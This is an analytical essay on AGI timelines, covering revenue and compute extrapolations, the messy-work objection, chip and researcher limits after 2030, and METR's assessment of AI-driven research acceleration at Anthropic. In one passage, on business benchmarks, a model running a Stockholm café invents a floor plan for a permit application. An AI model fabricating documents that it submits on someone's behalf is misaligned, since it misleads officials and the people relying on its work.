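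Short-run rates like this are a poor guide to future growth. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic had kept growing as it did in early 2026, its revenue would have equalled world GDP by early 2028. Its revenue actually grew from $47 billion in May to about $65 billion in September, a rate of only about 2.6x a year.

One company's slowdown makes 5.5x look like the wrong rate to extend, though it doesn't show that the industry's trend has ended. Todd thinks his LEAP forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

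The larger problem is that coding can't generate $10 trillion in revenue. Revenue can keep tripling only if AI moves into most other office work, so this extrapolation assumes what sceptics dispute.

### The objection from messy work

The best argument against the second premise is that, although AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks, most jobs consist largely of messy work, which lacks a quick check of success for reinforcement learning to use. 80,000 Hours gave a medical example in its June 2025 newsletter: AI can already diagnose accurately, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment means responding to changing needs.

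Todd illustrates how much this could matter with the example of a software engineer who spends half the working week coding. If AI makes coding 10 times faster, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 weeks, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding would only double output. Todd's 2025 threshold for AI that meaningfully contributes to AI research was *more* than doubling a team's productivity, so AI could not reach it by speeding up only half the job. Engineers could partly avoid this limit by choosing projects that need more code.

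In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the gap was likely to last because models don't build up experience on the job as people do. People become good at a job by doing it and learning from a few examples and corrections, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Patel argued that AI would be unable to learn most jobs without this kind of continual learning, and that achieving it might require a breakthrough. He thought models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but becoming useful at the slower pace predicted by people with long timelines.

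Todd replies that more pretraining combined with longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, might be enough. The useful coding agents that arrived in late 2025 give this some support because, as Wiblin points out, they came without any visible progress on continual learning. But they were useful mainly for well-specified projects, which is consistent with Patel's argument.

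Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, went much further and put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard argued that language models mostly memorise and fail on truly new problems, that benchmarks include only what software can grade, and that models were making little difference to productivity. Bouchard concluded that AGI would need a new paradigm, which could not be developed from first concept to AGI in that time. Bouchard's demanding definition of AGI also required a system to learn from as little data as a human does.

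Some of Bouchard's argument is now out of date. Bouchard said that models had not made any novel scientific discoveries, and agreed in the comments that new proofs a model derived from the mathematical literature would count as a novel idea. Within a year AI had solved hundreds of open maths problems. The claim about new paradigms was too confident even at the time. As one reader replied, language models went from an obscure paper in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams seven years later. Bouchard answered that they still weren't AGI. That is true, but a probability below 0.1% requires near certainty that no other method could go further in the same time.

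Bouchard's point about grading is much stronger. Toby Ord made the same point about METR's tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), noting that software could score all of them and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

### How AI does on messy work

Todd's main reply is that AI is improving at messy work about as fast as at other work, though from a lower base. His best evidence is from Kwa and colleagues, who rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. These were still software tasks with automatic scoring, so they exclude the messiest work. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

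Context also makes a large difference. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio holds more widely, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to only one to three hours of work for an experienced employee.

In 2025 Todd also argued that long tasks break down into short ones, so AI that masters the short ones should eventually manage the long ones. METR leaves out tasks that split easily into independent pieces, and the time horizons it measures have still grown, which supports his argument. But deciding how to break down messy work is often the hard part.

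Tests of office work give very different results depending on how much of the job they include. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has well-specified tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025, and that by July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer over one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. AI did the later grading, which may have favoured the models. On AA-Briefcase, which involves a month of work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands, Fable fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

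Running a business is harder still. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine. The best models used to finish with about $1,000, and a year later the best finished with about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. A model in charge of a real café in Stockholm hired staff and arranged the electricity, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. Two months after opening, the café had spent $16,000 of its $18,000.

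Later evidence is similar. In August, Ajeya Cotra of METR reviewed a set of January predictions for the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI's progress in maths was well ahead of expectations, but AI still clearly could not organise a 100-guest wedding. Cotra had given it a 20% chance of being able to by the end of the year. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

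The forecast depends on whether the large gap in these results is closing. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Suppose AI's horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software but doubles just as fast. At one doubling every four months, it would reach software's current level in a little over two years, and a field 1,000 times behind would take just over three. With seven-month doublings, the waits would be about four and six years. If AI improves more slowly than that at messy work, the delay could last decades. Wiblin says no existing evaluation can show which is happening, because nobody has a common scale for comparing progress on the two kinds of work.

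## Why 2030 matters and why AGI may come later

The waits above hold only if AI keeps improving at its present rate. Todd's third premise is that this rate can't last much beyond 2030, because compute and research staff can't keep growing as fast as they have. By his latest estimate, progress that now takes two years could then take five to seven.

### The limits on growth

Between 2025 and 2026 Todd became less worried about money and more worried about chips.

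| Limit | 2025 article | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Money for training after 2028 | Ten times more compute costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and the next step costs trillions | A hundred times more costs trillions, but AI revenue might pay for it |
| Advanced chip capacity | Mostly used for phones, with room for 5x more AI chips | About half used for AI, with room for 2x more |
| Growth in chip production after that | Hard to scale | About 20% a year from 2029 |
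| Share of US electricity | 4% by 2028, and 40% after another tenfold increase | The same, but AI companies could pay two to three times the price |
| Researchers | Growth slows in the early 2030s | The same |

In 2025 Todd thought companies could afford training runs of about $10 billion by 2028. Spending trillions would require AI to be a top military priority or to be earning trillions already. In the version 80,000 Hours now publishes, he thinks AI revenue could reach trillions in one to three years. The limit on spending therefore depends on how revenue grows. If AI can't do most office work, revenue will level off, cheaper open models will catch up, and companies could run short of money before chips.

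TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes all the world's leading AI chips. Production of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because they have taken over capacity that used to make phone chips. Their share of capacity can only double about once more. If the number of AI chips doubles every year, as spending on them has, and total capacity grows by 20% a year, their share will reach that limit in about 16 months, or early 2028.

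After that, TSMC can make more AI chips only by building more factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines. Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might support only 20% more chips a year. If each year's chips are also 30% better, compute grows by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Compute now grows at least threefold a year. Wiblin cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is 3.3x a year.

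The 20% figure comes from remarks by the head of a chip-analysis firm and fits a forecast by the AI Futures Project. It might be too low, because TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years and an industry earning trillions could pay for much more. But a new factory takes about two years to build, so money invested in 2028 would produce few extra chips before 2030. A war over Taiwan would reduce chip supply far more, since it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%.

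Electricity is a softer limit because it is only a small part of the cost of running AI. The difficulty is building power plants quickly enough. The 4% starting point is also uncertain. A RAND report that Todd cites projects that AI will need 8.4% of US capacity by 2028, and ten times that would be 84%.

Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress takes a growing research workforce. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate, it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. These figures are only a rough guide because many of the employees sell products rather than do research, but they show why Todd expects talent to run short in the early 2030s.

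### How much progress would slow

In the 2025 article, Todd considered what would happen if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. He wrote that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took 2.5 years, would then take more than 14. This is right only if effective compute, the product of the two, grows by 50% a year in total. If each grows by 50%, effective compute multiplies by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 each year.

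At today's rates, effective compute grows 243-fold in 2.5 years if both inputs triple each year, or about 500-fold at Todd's other figure of 12x a year. At 2.25x a year, the same increases would take 6.8 and 7.7 years. The same progress would therefore take about three times as long, which is roughly half the slowdown Todd claimed.

His 2026 figures fit the corrected arithmetic. He now says that two years of progress would take 3–5 years if only compute slows and 5–7 if the research workforce slows as well. If compute grows by 50% a year and efficiency still triples each year, two years of progress would take about three years. If both grow by 50% a year, it would take 5.4 to 6.1. The upper end of his first range allows for a chip shortage also slowing the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. This may be the shortage's main effect on progress, since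 Kaplan says that algorithms have recently contributed more than compute.

### Does the chance of AGI fall after 2030?

Todd expects the yearly chance of reaching research-capable AI to drop if it hasn't arrived by 2028–2032. This assumes that discovery depends more on how fast the inputs are growing than on how large they are.

The assumption has a reasonable basis. If AGI requires an unknown amount of effective compute, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, then the chance of reaching AGI in a given year depends on how fast effective compute grows. It now grows about tenfold a year. At 2.25x a year, a tenfold increase would take almost three years, and the yearly chance would fall to about a third of its current level.

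But suppose AGI depends instead on an idea that any experiment has a small chance of revealing. The chance of finding it in a given year then depends on how many experiments researchers run. If compute grows by 50% a year after 2029, they will have more than twice as much in 2031 as in 2029, so the chance will be higher. On this view AGI could easily arrive in the mid-2030s, when the world would have far more chips and researchers than it has today. However, Todd also points out that discoveries get harder. If they get harder quickly enough, even a huge research effort will produce fewer of them each year unless it keeps growing.

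Nobody knows which picture is more accurate. If the second is, progress still slows around 2030, but it no longer follows that AGI will arrive either by then or much later.

The milder slowdown also weakens the 2025 article's two-way split. If AI in 2029 is two years short of the threshold at today's pace, it would reach the threshold between 2034 and 2036 under the milder slowdown. Todd's medium scenario in the 2026 revision covers this case, which also fits the AI Futures Project's forecast, in which compute growth slows gradually rather than stopping.

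### AI that does AI research

Todd argues that AI could get past the limits by doing the research itself. The most extreme version is a software intelligence explosion, which Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes as AI quickly becoming smarter by improving its own algorithms, without new chips or data centres. This would end the shortage of researchers and make slow chip production much less important.

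Todd's 2026 case starts with coding. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up from AI rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates a lower current gain of about 2x at AI companies, but projects 20x in 2028 if the trend continues. It estimates that a 20x gain would be enough to start accelerating AI progress. Todd thinks the resulting feedback loop could produce three to five years of progress in less than one.

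Toby Ord doubts that coding is what holds research back. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he argues that researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. Current models may be able to drive progress if it is mostly hill-climbing, meaning many small improvements that researchers can test, but they haven't yet shown that they can if it depends on rare ideas such as connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord adds that progress could level off even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, because the problems might get harder faster than the AI improves.

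He also thinks a very intelligent system might still be unready for most senior jobs, like a brilliant graduate with no experience. Some experience takes calendar time, because running more copies can't provide experience of a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. He guesses the delay could be six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The delay matters more under Todd's stricter 2026 definition of AGI. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century.

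### Erdil's case for a longer wait

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) presents the most detailed argument against Todd's timeline. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected automating all remote work to take about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

Erdil begins with revenue, as Todd later did. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely. If revenue at the chip designer Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. Erdil's threshold is twice Todd's $10 trillion, but if revenue triples every year, the difference adds less than eight months. They disagree almost entirely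 about whether growth will slow, and in 2026 AI companies' revenue grew faster than before.

Erdil's second argument is about hardware. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at the tasks agents perform. He concludes that the work AI learns last will need the most compute to automate, and that replacing all remote workers will at first take about as much compute as their brains use. He estimates that the world's brains perform roughly 10²⁵ operations a second, compared with 4 × 10²¹ for all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy ten times as much compute as all those brains provide.

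Todd's growth rates imply an earlier date. If compute triples every year until the end of 2028 and then grows by 50% a year, it will match the combined computing power of the world's brains in about 2037. So even someone who accepts Erdil's hardware argument has reason to expect automation in the late 2030s, although the estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong by a large factor.

His third argument is that software alone can't sustain the feedback loop. A researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so it won't be much easier to automate. AI researchers also need data and compute for experiments, and many important algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a system restricted to small experiments might never find them. Erdil expected the explosive phase to come later, once AI had automated much of the economy and could also speed up chip production. He conceded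 that his arguments against a software-only loop were "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster over the next decade without much more compute.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Erdil wrote before anyone outside the companies had good evidence on how much AI was speeding up research. METR published such evidence in November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

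The main published measurement uses Anthropic's index of overall capability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought the lower estimate for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

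METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level.

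Readers outside Anthropic can't fully check this. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

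A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments:

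algorithmic progress = √labour × √experiment compute

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour if experiment compute stays the same. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

By the same formula, Todd's 2025 threshold, a doubling of researchers' productivity, would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and total progress by only about a fifth. For total progress to go from twice its old rate to four times, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they once did. That takes 49 times the original research labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. To sustain the loop, AI would have to become more useful to researchers very quickly. Cotra thinks it might, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence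 within a year.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, treats METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable models have clearly supplied much more research labour, which has roughly doubled progress without running into a compute limit. This rules out the view that limited compute makes extra labour almost useless, but not the possibility that a limit takes effect later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

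METR also measured progress while the industry's supply of chips was growing quickly. For AI to sustain progress past 2030, the loop has to work when the chip supply is growing slowly, and Anthropic's results can't show that it does. We can't infer much from them about messy work either, since most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Even so, the year's evidence has changed minds. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that it will equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

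Erdil has changed his views less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion published by Patel (2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that a software-only loop would produce extreme acceleration within three years. That is at least as high as the chance he gave in 2025 for a whole decade, though he defined the event differently. His median date for full automation is 2040.

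Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a loop within three years above 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate the whole research process in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil accepts that better AI will make better use of a fixed supply of chips, but he doubts that the gains can continue through many tenfold improvements.
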